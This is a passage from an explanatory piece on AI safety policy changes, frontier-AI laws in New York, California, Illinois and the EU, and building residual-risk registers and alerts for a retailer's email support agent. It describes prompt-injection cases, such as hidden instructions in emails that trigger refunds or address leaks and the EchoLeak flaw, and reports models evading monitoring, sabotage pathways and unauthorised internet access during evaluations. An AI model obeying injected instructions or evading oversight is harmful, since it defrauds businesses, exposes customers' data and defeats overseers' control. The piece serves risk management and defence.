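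- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one loses the ability to do safety research on advanced models. The argument is serious, though Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not arisen when it changed the policy.

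The change also reversed the default when evidence is unclear. Under the old pledge, Anthropic had to stop if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. Under the new one, it has no duty to delay unless it has good evidence about other companies' models or safeguards, and it expects that it will often lack enough information. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and the current version says it "would strongly consider" doing so in other cases. Any company is free to pause, so these statements add no commitment that outsiders can hold Anthropic to.

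In exchange, Version 3.0 introduced the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is a public list of safety goals. Anthropic grades its own progress against these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. Since July 2026 the company must also disclose each redaction in the public version of a Risk Report. These documents give outsiders more to check, but the policy constrains Anthropic less in the situation that matters most, when a model is dangerous and competitors are close behind.

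OpenAI had already given itself similar flexibility. The Decoder reported in 2025 that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk did not increase. Outsiders cannot measure overall risk, so they could not tell whether OpenAI had met that condition.

### Dated versions and change logs

A buyer who approved a supplier in 2025 partly because of a pledge to pause would want to know that the supplier had dropped it. Anthropic makes such changes fairly easy to find by keeping dated earlier versions of its policy online, logging changes, and providing redlines (copies with the alterations marked) for several updates. But it lists no redline for version 3.0, a complete rewrite, so readers have to rely on Anthropic's explanation or compare the two texts themselves.

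Small edits also deserve attention. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer had to protect against any sophisticated insiders. The earlier version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main threat came from large numbers of users getting round its safeguards. That may be right, but a reader who compared only the headings of the two versions would have missed the change.

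Companies can also change their deadlines. Anthropic's first policy called for new evaluations every three months, and in October 2024 the company disclosed that it had completed the latest round three days late. It extended the interval to six months in the next version, explaining that the shorter one had put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting such a small lapse, which it could identify only because the policy set a specific deadline. The same evaluations would have been on time under the revised policy, so anyone judging the company's record needs to know which version was in force.

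Companies also change what their policies cover. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treats mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk under its framework. Someone who read only the new version would find no entry on the subject and might assume OpenAI had never considered it.

When the retailer relies on a supplier's policy, it should save a copy and record the version number and date, not just keep a link. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy, five of them in 2026, and a copy of its update page made in June would not include the five changes the company made in July.

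### What American states require

New York law now requires part of this good practice. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, a large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer also violates the act if it fails to follow its own framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

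California's governor had already signed the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws. The New York text therefore gives a good idea of all three.

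New York defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later modifications. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A developer whose group had revenues above $500 million in the previous year is a large frontier developer and has extra duties. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Such incidents include help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control.

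Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, respond to incidents and use outside assessors. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, with the release date, intended uses, restrictions, supported languages and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and of how outsiders were involved. A system card can serve as this report. The required content is much narrower than what an agent's card needs, since it leaves out the agent's tools and permissions and the results of prompt-injection tests.

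Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full text for five years. Other documents go only to the state. Normally every three months, large developers send a New York office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests.

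Incident reports are also confidential. A critical safety incident in New York means one of the following:

- someone obtains, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that training has adjusted), and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

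The developer must report such an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. If staff learn enough at noon on Saturday, the report is due by noon on Tuesday, even if the investigation is unfinished. The report needs only the date, a plain description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The developer may amend it later. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

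California's ordinary deadline is longer, at 15 days, but drops to 24 hours for imminent harm, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, set a 72-hour limit that the firm called "aggressive". New York and Illinois have since adopted the same limit.

The public will learn little from these reports. Johnson (2025) reports in the news site CalMatters that, from 2027, California will publish anonymised findings that don't name the models involved. New York's annual report, due from January 2028, will also be anonymised and aggregated. A retailer could read both and still not know whether its supplier had reported an incident.

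Illinois differs mainly in requiring independent audits of large developers. Law firms disagree about how much of these audits the public will see. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that within 30 days of receiving the audit report, developers must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* mentions only a "high-level summary" for the public, with the report going to the state on request. Anyone who needs to comply should go by the enacted text.

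The start dates are similarly confusing. The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but Davis Wright Tremaine dates the duties on frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028. New York's law also starts on January 1, 2027, according to the copy of the statute in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, checked in November 2026. JD Supra's legal commentary *From Transparency to Oversight* gives July 1, 2027 instead.

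Developers have responded to these laws with additional documents. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which relates its practices to California's law and the European code of practice, while keeping the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also addresses the statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. The separation matters for enforcement because New York penalises developers for breaking their own "frontier AI framework". The legal definition is broad and might include a voluntary policy, but a developer could argue that it covers only the document published to comply with the law. Readers should therefore check which of a company's documents contains the promise they care about.

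### What the European Union requires

The EU AI Act covers more kinds of business than the American laws because many of its duties depend on what a system does. It classes some systems as high-risk, including certain ones used for hiring, credit scoring and education. The provider of such a system, usually the company that developed it, must prepare technical documentation before the system goes on sale or into use, and keep it up to date. The provider must also manage risks throughout the system's life and judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. These records are for the authorities, and providers generally do not have to publish them.

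Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit falls to 10 days for a death, and to two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The 2026 Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the high-risk duties. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

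Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind most agents, have had separate duties since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation for regulators and give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess systemic risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a deadline of two to 15 days for the initial report, depending on the harm. The limit for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model is five days.

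| Law | Who must comply | What the public sees | What authorities receive | Deadline for incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework and transparency reports | Internal-use risk summaries and incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent harm |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same | Same, plus a disclosure statement on ownership and contacts | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent harm |
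| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same, plus a summary or redacted copy of the audit | Incident reports and audit reports | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent harm |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly providers, with lighter duties for deployers | Technical documentation stays private | Technical documentation on request; incident reports | 15 days; 10 or 2 in graver cases |
| EU AI Act and code, most powerful general-purpose models | Model providers | Summaries of safety documents where needed | Full safety documents and incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the code |

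### What the laws leave out for a deployer

None of the three American laws would require the retailer to write anything about its support agent. The retailer has not trained a frontier model, and New York does not regulate deployers as a separate class, according to JD Supra. The New York law uses "deploy" to mean a developer making a model available to others. If the retailer fine-tuned a purchased model, training it a little further on its own data, it would probably remain exempt, because the definition covers someone who has personally used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power.

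The harms are also far too small to qualify. It would take five million wrongful refunds at the $200 maximum to reach $1 billion. The agent handles 10,000 emails a day, so it would have to pay that maximum on every email for 500 days. An instruction that makes the agent disclose a customer's home address would not qualify either, even if the disclosure frightened the customer.

The retailer's legal duties in Europe depend on what the agent does. The AI Act does not list customer refunds as a high-risk use, so its high-risk rules would not require the retailer to give regulators technical documentation, an assessment of residual risk or reports of serious incidents. The retailer would still have to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system. If it used an agent to screen job applicants, the high-risk duties could apply from December 2027. As a deployer, it would then have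 to follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

Other laws still apply. If the agent emails a European customer's address to a stranger, data-protection law may require the retailer to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. This deadline applies because personal data was disclosed, and it would be the same if an employee had sent the email. No equivalent rule requires the retailer to report that its agent followed a hidden instruction and paid a refund.

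The New York law also gives a deployer little help after something goes wrong. It creates no right for private parties to sue, and a large developer can still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. The developer might well blame the retailer, which chose the refund limit and decided that nobody would read the replies.

The retailer has to rely on its contracts for most of what it needs to know. It can ask the model's developer and the agent platform to give notice before changing a model version or a default permission, and to report within a fixed number of hours any incident that affects its agent. It should define what triggers a report as carefully as it defines the deadline. A duty to report "critical safety incidents", a term from the state laws, would let the supplier say nothing about a newly discovered injection that works on the refund tool.

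## How is a register of residual risks built?

No law requires the retailer to record what can still go wrong with its support agent, so a register is worth the effort only if managers use it to make decisions. They need to know what could happen, how much risk remains with the controls running, who has accepted that risk, and when that acceptance expires.

Quinn and colleagues offer a register template with 12 fields. Each entry has a number, priority, description and category. It also gives the likelihood, the impact and a rating that combines the two, then the type, cost and description of the response, the owner and the current status. Their process draws on several models, including ISO 31000, a risk-management standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO defines a register only as a "record of information about identified risks", which leaves the choice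 of fields open.

The template needs additions for an agent. It has no field for uncertainty or residual risk, although Quinn and colleagues later tell staff to record residual risk. The dates of the last and next assessments go into a "risk detail record", a longer file linked to the register. NIST (2021) published machine-readable formats for both, so software could keep them consistent. But the register itself should show when a decision lapses, because an agent's tools can change in an afternoon and a manager may open only the register.

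The description should connect a cause to a consequence. Quinn and colleagues point out that "I'm worried about floods" is too vague to analyse, whereas a storm surge that floods a data centre, damages file servers and interrupts sales is specific enough to estimate. "Prompt injection" is just as vague, so the retailer could instead write that a hidden instruction in a customer's email makes the agent pay a refund that isn't owed. The estimate should also cover secondary losses, such as the staff time spent on each case.

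Quinn and colleagues list four possible decisions:

- **Accept.** The risk is within the limit the organisation has set, and staff only monitor it.
- **Reduce.** Staff add or strengthen a control.
- **Transfer.** Another party, such as an insurer, bears part of the cost. Customers' lost trust stays with the retailer.
- **Avoid.** The retailer gives up the activity, for example by taking the refund tool away from the agent, and loses the benefit along with the risk.

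Each entry's owner should be one person with the authority to carry out the decision. An engineer may maintain the refund check, but if the head of customer support decides to tolerate wrongful refunds to keep service fast, the head of customer support should own the entry.

### From 365 attempts to 3.65 refunds

The retailer receives about one injection a day, or 365 a year. The model followed 5% of injections in the retailer's tests, which implies 18.25 wrongful refunds a year before the retailer adds its own controls. The model's resistance is arguably a control too, but 18.25 is a reasonable estimate of the inherent risk because that resistance came with the model and the retailer cannot switch it off. If the most expensive order costs $3,000 and there is no refund limit, the annual loss could reach about $55,000.

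Two controls reduce this. One is the $200 limit. The other is the automated check on every refund, which usually flags suspicious ones in time for staff to cancel them. In tests the check missed 20% of the refunds that injected emails had requested. The calculation seems simple:

365 attempts × 5% followed × 20% missed = 3.65 successes a year

At $200 each, the retailer would lose at most $730. However, the multiplication is valid only if the check misses 20% of the cases that have already fooled the model. In the notation of probability,

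P(followed and missed) = P(followed) × P(missed | followed)

where the bar means "given that". The retailer used P(missed), the rate over all injected emails. Its test consisted of 400 emails with five attempts each, and testers gave the check every requested refund, whether or not the agent had agreed to pay it. The results might look like this:

| | Check caught it | Check missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
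| Model followed the instruction | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Model ignored the instruction | 1,580 | 320 | 1,900 |
| Total | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |

The check missed 400 of 2,000 cases (20%), but 80 of the 100 that mattered (80%). The correct figure is therefore 365 × 5% × 80% = 14.6 successes a year, four times the first estimate, with a maximum loss of $2,920.

A gap this large could arise if both controls rely on the same model. When a customer complains about a late parcel, the check can compare the claim with the carrier's tracking data. When a customer claims that the goods arrived broken, the check has no data to compare, so it uses the language model to judge from the email whether a refund is due. An email written to manipulate the model that gets past the first control therefore has a good chance of getting past the second.

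Using a different model helps, but the errors may still overlap because some attacks are harder to spot. The first control removes the easy ones, so the second gets a harder set than the one its developers tested it on. Controls can also fail together for ordinary reasons, such as a faulty software update or a shared login.

These dependencies usually make a register understate risk, and the error grows with each added control. Suppose the retailer adds a second check that uses the same model and has a 20% miss rate. Assuming independence, the estimate falls from 3.65 to 0.73 a year. If the second check misses exactly what the first misses, the true figure is still 14.6, or 20 times the estimate. A register can also overstate risk when engineers design one control specifically for the cases another misses, but they have to look for those cases first.

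If the retailer hasn't tested the controls in sequence, the number of successful injections that the check misses could be anywhere from 0 to 18.25, the total number of successful injections. A cautious owner would record 18.25, assuming the check catches none, until somebody has tested it on emails that fooled the model.

### Uncertainty, limits and expiry

A figure such as 14.6 looks more exact than it is. The number of attempts is probably the weakest input, since the retailer counts only the injections that somebody later recognised. Suppose its staff are 90% confident in each of these ranges: 200 to 700 attempts a year, 3% to 8% followed, and 70% to 87% of those missed. Multiplying the low values gives about 4 successes and the high values about 49, but the three estimates are unlikely to all be that far off in the same direction. If their errors are unrelated, the 90% range for the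 result is roughly 6 to 32. For such problems, Quinn and colleagues suggest Monte Carlo simulation, in which software repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs.

Their guide also includes a curve showing that an imaginary organisation has about a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more in a year. Managers often find this kind of statement easier to use than an average. If successful attacks are independent, the chance of at least ten in a year is below 1% when the yearly average is 3.65, and about 92% when it is 14.6. Successes will probably cluster, because fraudsters copy tricks that work, so very bad years are more likely than this calculation implies.

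A year of experience could show which average is closer to the truth. There would be only a 3% chance of eight or more successes if the lower average were right, and a 2% chance of seven or fewer if the higher one were. But the retailer would need people to review some paid refunds by hand to find those its check had missed, because a low count from the check alone might only mean that the check was failing.

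The owner also needs a limit to compare the estimate with. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) separates risk appetite, the general level of risk an organisation will take, from risk tolerance, which puts a measurable limit on it. The retailer might be willing to lose a little money in return for quick refunds, and set its tolerance at 20 wrongful refunds a year. The finished entry could read as follows:

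| Field | Refund entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A hidden instruction in a customer's email makes the agent pay an unjustified refund of up to $200 |
| Inherent estimate | 18 a year, up to $3,000 each |
| Controls | $200 limit in the payment service; automated refund check; staff last tested both together on October 1, 2026 |
| Residual estimate | 15 a year (range 6 to 32), costing up to about $3,000 (range $1,200 to $6,400) |
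| Owner | Head of customer support |
| Decision | Accept up to 20 a year, because approving every refund by hand would cost more |
| Alert and runbook | Refund that conflicts with tracking data; wrongful-refund runbook |
| Expiry | March 31, 2027; staff then approve every refund until the owner renews the decision |
| Review triggers | New model, tool or memory; higher refund limit; change to the check; more than 20 successes in 12 months |

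The default in the expiry row gives the owner a reason to act, because a busy manager can ignore a date on which nothing changes. The triggers are needed because the estimate describes only one configuration. If an engineer raises the limit to $2,000 in November, nobody should keep relying on the old decision until March.

The correction from 3.65 to 14.6 probably wouldn't change this decision, since $2,920 is a small loss for a company that answers 10,000 emails a day. The same mistake in an entry about customers' home addresses would be much more serious.

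### Red, amber and green

Many organisations fill in registers with scores instead of estimates. Staff rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiply the two, and colour the result green, amber or red. Quinn and colleagues include a risk matrix of this type, with words instead of numbers, though they prefer quantitative methods where suitable data exist. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, observed that national and international standards had encouraged risk matrices, but that little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions.

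The scores are ordinal, meaning that they give an order without saying how far apart the steps are. A runner who finishes second has not necessarily taken twice as long as the winner, and a likelihood of 4 is not necessarily twice a likelihood of 2. Multiplying such numbers can put risks in the wrong order, even on a carefully defined scale like this one:

| Score | Likelihood | Cost per event |
|---|---|---|
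| 1 | Once a century | $100 |
| 2 | Once a decade | $1,000 |
| 3 | Once a year | $10,000 |
| 4 | Ten times a year | $100,000 |
| 5 | 100 times a year | $1 million |

A once-a-century event that costs $1 million scores 1 × 5 = 5, and its average loss is $10,000 a year. A once-a-decade event that costs $10,000 scores 2 × 3 = 6, and its average loss is $1,000 a year. The smaller risk gets the higher score. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which the categories of an American military standard also reverse the ranking of two fuel leaks. Adding the scores in the first example would give the right order, because every step on that scale is a factor of ten. This fix doesn't work for a matrix whose steps are words such as "possible" and "major".

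Wide categories also hide differences. On the scale above, 3.65 and 14.6 refunds a year are both closest to "ten times a year", so discovering that the controls fail together would not change the score. Pickering notes in *Risk matrices* that people use matrices to show how well a control has worked. On this scale, a control that cut wrongful refunds from 30 a year to four would appear to have no effect, while one that cut them from 33 to 31 would improve the score because it crossed a category boundary.

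Risk consultants still have reasons to use the matrix. Talbot (2018) argues that matrices bring some consistency to priorities, keep workshops focused and direct managers to the most serious risks, and that the discussion they prompt is sometimes more useful than the rating. He acknowledges that they can unambiguously compare only a small fraction of pairs of hazards, and that biased or inexperienced users can get misleading ratings from them. He also objects to studying a poorly defined matrix apart from its inputs, which he compares to judging a medicine by a laboratory toxicity test that does not reflect how people use it.

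This defence works best for the meeting. A support manager and an engineer who place the same risk in different squares may discover that one of them knows about a fraud the other doesn't. The defence is weaker for the finished register, where managers who weren't at the meeting sort the entries by score and spend money accordingly. The retailer could use colours in the meeting, then write numerical estimates for anything the agent can do without approval. It can also list money and affected customers separately, because multiplying them into one score would assume a dollar value for each leaked address that nobody has agreed on.

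### The nearest published equivalents

Companies rarely publish full registers, so outsiders have to learn from documents that contain some of the same fields. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February comes fairly close to a full register. Its summary table covers four catastrophic threats, including sabotage by AI models and new biological weapons.

| Register field | What the February summary gives |
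|---|---|
| Scenario | A paragraph on each threat, including the people or models that might cause it |
| Inherent estimate | A description of what the models can do, without a number |
| Controls | A list for each threat, such as monitoring and filters |
| Residual estimate | A phrase, from "very low" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |
| Owner | No row |
| Decision | One judgement for all four: continued development passes a "societal cost-benefit test" |
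| Expiry | No row; Anthropic expects to publish a new report every three to six months |
| Review triggers | No row |

The full report gives much more detail, including eight separate pathways for sabotage. Anthropic also distinguishes between the risk its systems add to what other developers already cause and the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. A retailer might make the same distinction when comparing suppliers, since the total risk can be high even when the added risk is low.

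Other Anthropic documents partly supply the missing dates and triggers. Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage (2025) gave an evidence cutoff of August 20 and a completion date of October 26, so readers could see that the evidence was already two months old. It also set conditions under which the assessment would still apply to a later model. A new model, Claude Mythos Preview, prompted Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) in April. Three days after publication, the company corrected its description of one control to say that its attack tests had covered a key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. A register should also distinguish tests of a component from tests of the whole system, because a result for one component is weak evidence of how often the others fail.

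Verbal risk ratings are easy to dispute and hard to check. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to some unpublished material when it examined Anthropic's "very low" rating for risk from automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support the rating. System cards use similar phrases, and in June 2026 Anthropic corrected the executive summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had called alignment risk "low" where the detailed section called it "very low". Without a number behind each phrase, a reader cannot tell how much that correction mattered.

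Anthropic's August report raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. But *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web) adds that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" and had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. The single rating therefore combined Anthropic's best estimate with its uncertainty about that estimate. With a range, Anthropic could have kept the estimate and raised only the upper end.

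*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, describes a second change. Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and retroactively changed its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. The company had relied for those months on a control that was not fully working, which is a good reason to record the date of the last test beside every control in a register.

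### A shared assumption in the August report

The August report goes further than the summary table in breaking a risk into parts. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, explains the method. Anthropic divides naturally emerging misalignment that could cause harm through its listed pathways into three types: known, unknown and pervasive, and unknown but limited to particular contexts. For each type it considers a product that closely resembles the refund calculation:

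risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic then gives qualitative arguments for the size of most of these factors. For example, it rates unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and considers harm from it "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Many of the arguments depend on the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to undermine oversight without detection). If that claim is true, the absence of observed sabotage is good evidence that there is little of it. If the claim is false, Anthropic has probably underestimated how often misalignment occurs and overestimated how much of it the safeguards would stop.

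In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz says Anthropic acknowledges that many other claims would fail along with the first. He disputes the claim that safeguards would probably limit pervasive misalignment. Such misalignment could exist only if the company had failed to notice it, he argues, and a company is unlikely to have contained something it hasn't noticed. As in the refund problem, the relevant measure is how well a safeguard works in the cases that have already escaped detection, which may be much worse than its average performance.

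The August report also argues that a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, many of them where Anthropic monitors activity, and that staff would detect at least one. A monitor with an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt would miss ten in a row about 0.1% of the time, but a monitor that cannot recognise that kind of attempt would miss all ten. Mowshowitz is sceptical, and points to evaluations in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review. These were evaluations rather than the internal work the argument covers, but they show that many opportunities to detect a problem do not guarantee detection.

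An outside reviewer might test these dependencies. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request such a review, but Mowshowitz reports that the Trust did not request one for the August report. He still considers the reports valuable because they disclose unflattering facts that Anthropic could have withheld.

System cards sometimes also contain a decision about risk. OpenAI's explanation of why it launched its always-on agents with known weaknesses is close to a reasoned acceptance of residual risk. A customer that connects such an agent to a payment system still needs its own register entry, with a limit and an owner.

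### Five more entries for the support agent

The retailer's other entries can be shorter than its refund entry. All the figures are invented, but each follows from the description of the agent so far.

| Scenario | Current controls | Residual estimate | Owner and decision | Expiry and main trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data leak through replies.** A hidden instruction makes the agent send a stranger another customer's address | Agent can email only the person who wrote in; automated checks on some replies | About 18 a year if the 5% rate applies; untested | Head of privacy: reduce, by blocking replies with an address from someone else's order; insure part of the cost | November 30, 2026; any confirmed leak |
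| **Poisoned memory.** Saved text contains an instruction that takes effect during a later email | Memory off; agent cannot edit orders | Not measured; customers' delivery notes remain a possible route | Head of engineering: avoid memory; reduce the risk from delivery notes | June 30, 2027; anyone switches on memory |
| **Over-broad credentials.** The agent's account can read every order, though each email concerns one customer | Read-only access; log of each lookup | One successful injection could reach any customer's order | Head of security: reduce, by limiting lookups to the sender's own orders | December 15, 2026; new tool or database |
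| **Supplier model change.** A new model follows more hidden instructions than the old one | Fixed model version; 2,000 test attempts before any switch | About three more wrongful refunds a year for each extra percentage point followed | Product manager: reduce; transfer part of the cost by contract | March 31, 2027; notice from the supplier |
| **Action outside the task.** With no attacker involved, the agent misreads an email and refunds the wrong order | $200 limit; staff review 200 random emails a week | No errors in 10,400 emails; up to about 1,050 a year still plausible | Head of customer support: reduce, by reviewing refunds instead of random emails | January 31, 2027; any error in the sample |

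The data-leak estimate could be far too low. Its 5% rate comes from tests in which hidden instructions asked for refunds, and a model may respond differently to hidden requests for data. ChatGPT agent failed against 33% of such attacks in OpenAI's 2025 tests. At that rate, 365 attempts a year would cause about 120 leaks. The retailer may have fewer, because it uses a newer model and most of its attackers are probably less skilled than OpenAI's testers, but the possible gap is a reason to test the model against hidden requests for data before the entry expires.

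Running the agent without memory removes only some of the risk that memory creates, because the order database can also store instructions. A customer can type one into an order's delivery notes, where it stays until the agent looks up the order weeks later. An owner who wrote "not applicable" because memory was off would have missed this risk.

Several entries also share causes. Limiting lookups to the sender's own orders would fix the excessive credentials and prevent most leaks of other customers' addresses. A worse model would increase both refunds and leaks, and might weaken the refund check on the same day. Quinn and colleagues recommend a separate entry for events that can happen at the same time, such as a website outage and a help-desk outage. The retailer's supplier entry serves this purpose, as long as its owner repeats the tests for every risk the model affects.

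The least dramatic entry, wrongful refunds, may involve the most money. The agent handles about 3.65 million emails a year, so an error in one email out of 100,000 would mean 36 or 37 mistakes a year. If staff review 10,400 emails and find no errors, they can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 3 in 10,400. At that rate, the agent could still pay about 1,050 wrongful refunds a year, worth up to $210,000. If the agent pays 500 refunds a day, staff could review 10,400 refunds instead. Finding no errors would lower the plausible maximum to about 53 wrongful refunds a year, or $10,500, for the same amount of work.

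## How does an alert lead to a triage decision?

The retailer's register entry for refunds includes an alert for any refund that conflicts with the carrier's tracking data. To raise that alert, software needs data on the refund, the order it belongs to and the status of the parcel. If the agent's logs leave out the order number, the software can't match the refund to a parcel, so the alert cannot fire.

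### The records an alert depends on

*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), lists 12 attributes worth logging. The table below matches the most important ones to the fields in *Gen AI*, a list from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises telemetry so that different monitoring products can read it.

| Record | CoSAI field | OpenTelemetry equivalent | What a responder learns |
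|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | `identity` | ID and name of the agent, but not of a person | Which account issued the refund |
| Prompt and output | `prompt_text`, `completion_text` | Input and output messages | What the email said and what the agent replied |
| Model version | `model_name/version` | Model requested, model that responded, agent version | Whether the supplier or an engineer changed something |
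| Retrieved documents | `retrieved_docs` | Document IDs and relevance scores | Which stored text the agent read |
| Tool calls with arguments | `tool_calls` | Tool name, arguments and result | How much the agent refunded, and on which order |
| Session identifier | `trace_id/session_id` | Conversation ID | Which email, lookup, refund and reply belong together |

A company can adopt these field names and still lack the records. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, in the version before its move to a new repository, monitoring software should not capture prompts and outputs unless the user opts in. Recording the arguments and results of tool calls is also optional. With the default settings, the retailer's log could show that the refund tool ran at 2:14 a.m. but not the amount, the order or the card. Without the card, the rule about five refunds to one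 card within an hour would never fire.

The defaults are reasonable because this content is bulky and often contains personal data. For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in a separate store with its own access rules and logging only a reference to it. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man suggests redacting prompts or storing a hash, a short fingerprint of the text. Investigators can use a hash to confirm that a recovered email is the one the agent read, but if nobody kept the email, they can't recover an instruction in it from the hash. CoSAI points out that a model often gives different outputs for the same input, so running the agent again may not help even if the email is recovered.

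Neither list in the table has a field for human approval. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader*, a commentary on a software vendor's site, argues that the OpenTelemetry fields suit a developer looking for bugs better than an auditor who wants to know who authorised an action. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, however, lists approval among the things to log. The retailer would have to add its own approval field for anyone to confirm later, from the agent's telemetry, that a staff member had approved a $900 refund.

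Field names can also change. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had not made an official release from it by August 21. The project had already removed an older field for prompts, `gen_ai.prompt`, without a direct replacement. An alert rule that searched that field would find nothing once the monitoring software stopped filling it, and staff could mistake the lack of alerts for a lack of problems. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, existing software should keep using its old version of the conventions by default, which reduces this danger. The retailer should still send a fake bad refund through the system after each update to see whether the alert fires.

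### Why a misled agent looks normal

Most security alerts are triggered by an unfamiliar login, a forbidden action, an error or an unusual volume of activity. A refund caused by a hidden instruction involves none of these. The agent uses its own account and a permitted tool, so the log line is the same as for a genuine refund. Some of CoSAI's other attributes, such as response time and the amount of text processed, can reveal that someone is flooding the system with requests, but one dishonest email among 10,000 would hardly affect them.

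*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of incidents into the system's design, its context and errors in how the agent handled the task. Investigators can identify a cause in the context, such as a prompt injection, only if they have records of the outside content the agent read. The paper's case study is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract confidential data without any action by the user. The public advisories left out the details that would explain why Copilot complied, so outsiders could not tell whether it had mistaken the hidden command for a user's request or had identified the command as malicious and followed it anyway.

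Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping the model's written reasoning, which can help, but they caution that it doesn't always reflect the reasoning that produced the action. The same text may also mislead a second language model, so the most dependable alert compares the agent's action with a fact the sender could not have written, such as the carrier's tracking data.

### A severity scale for agents

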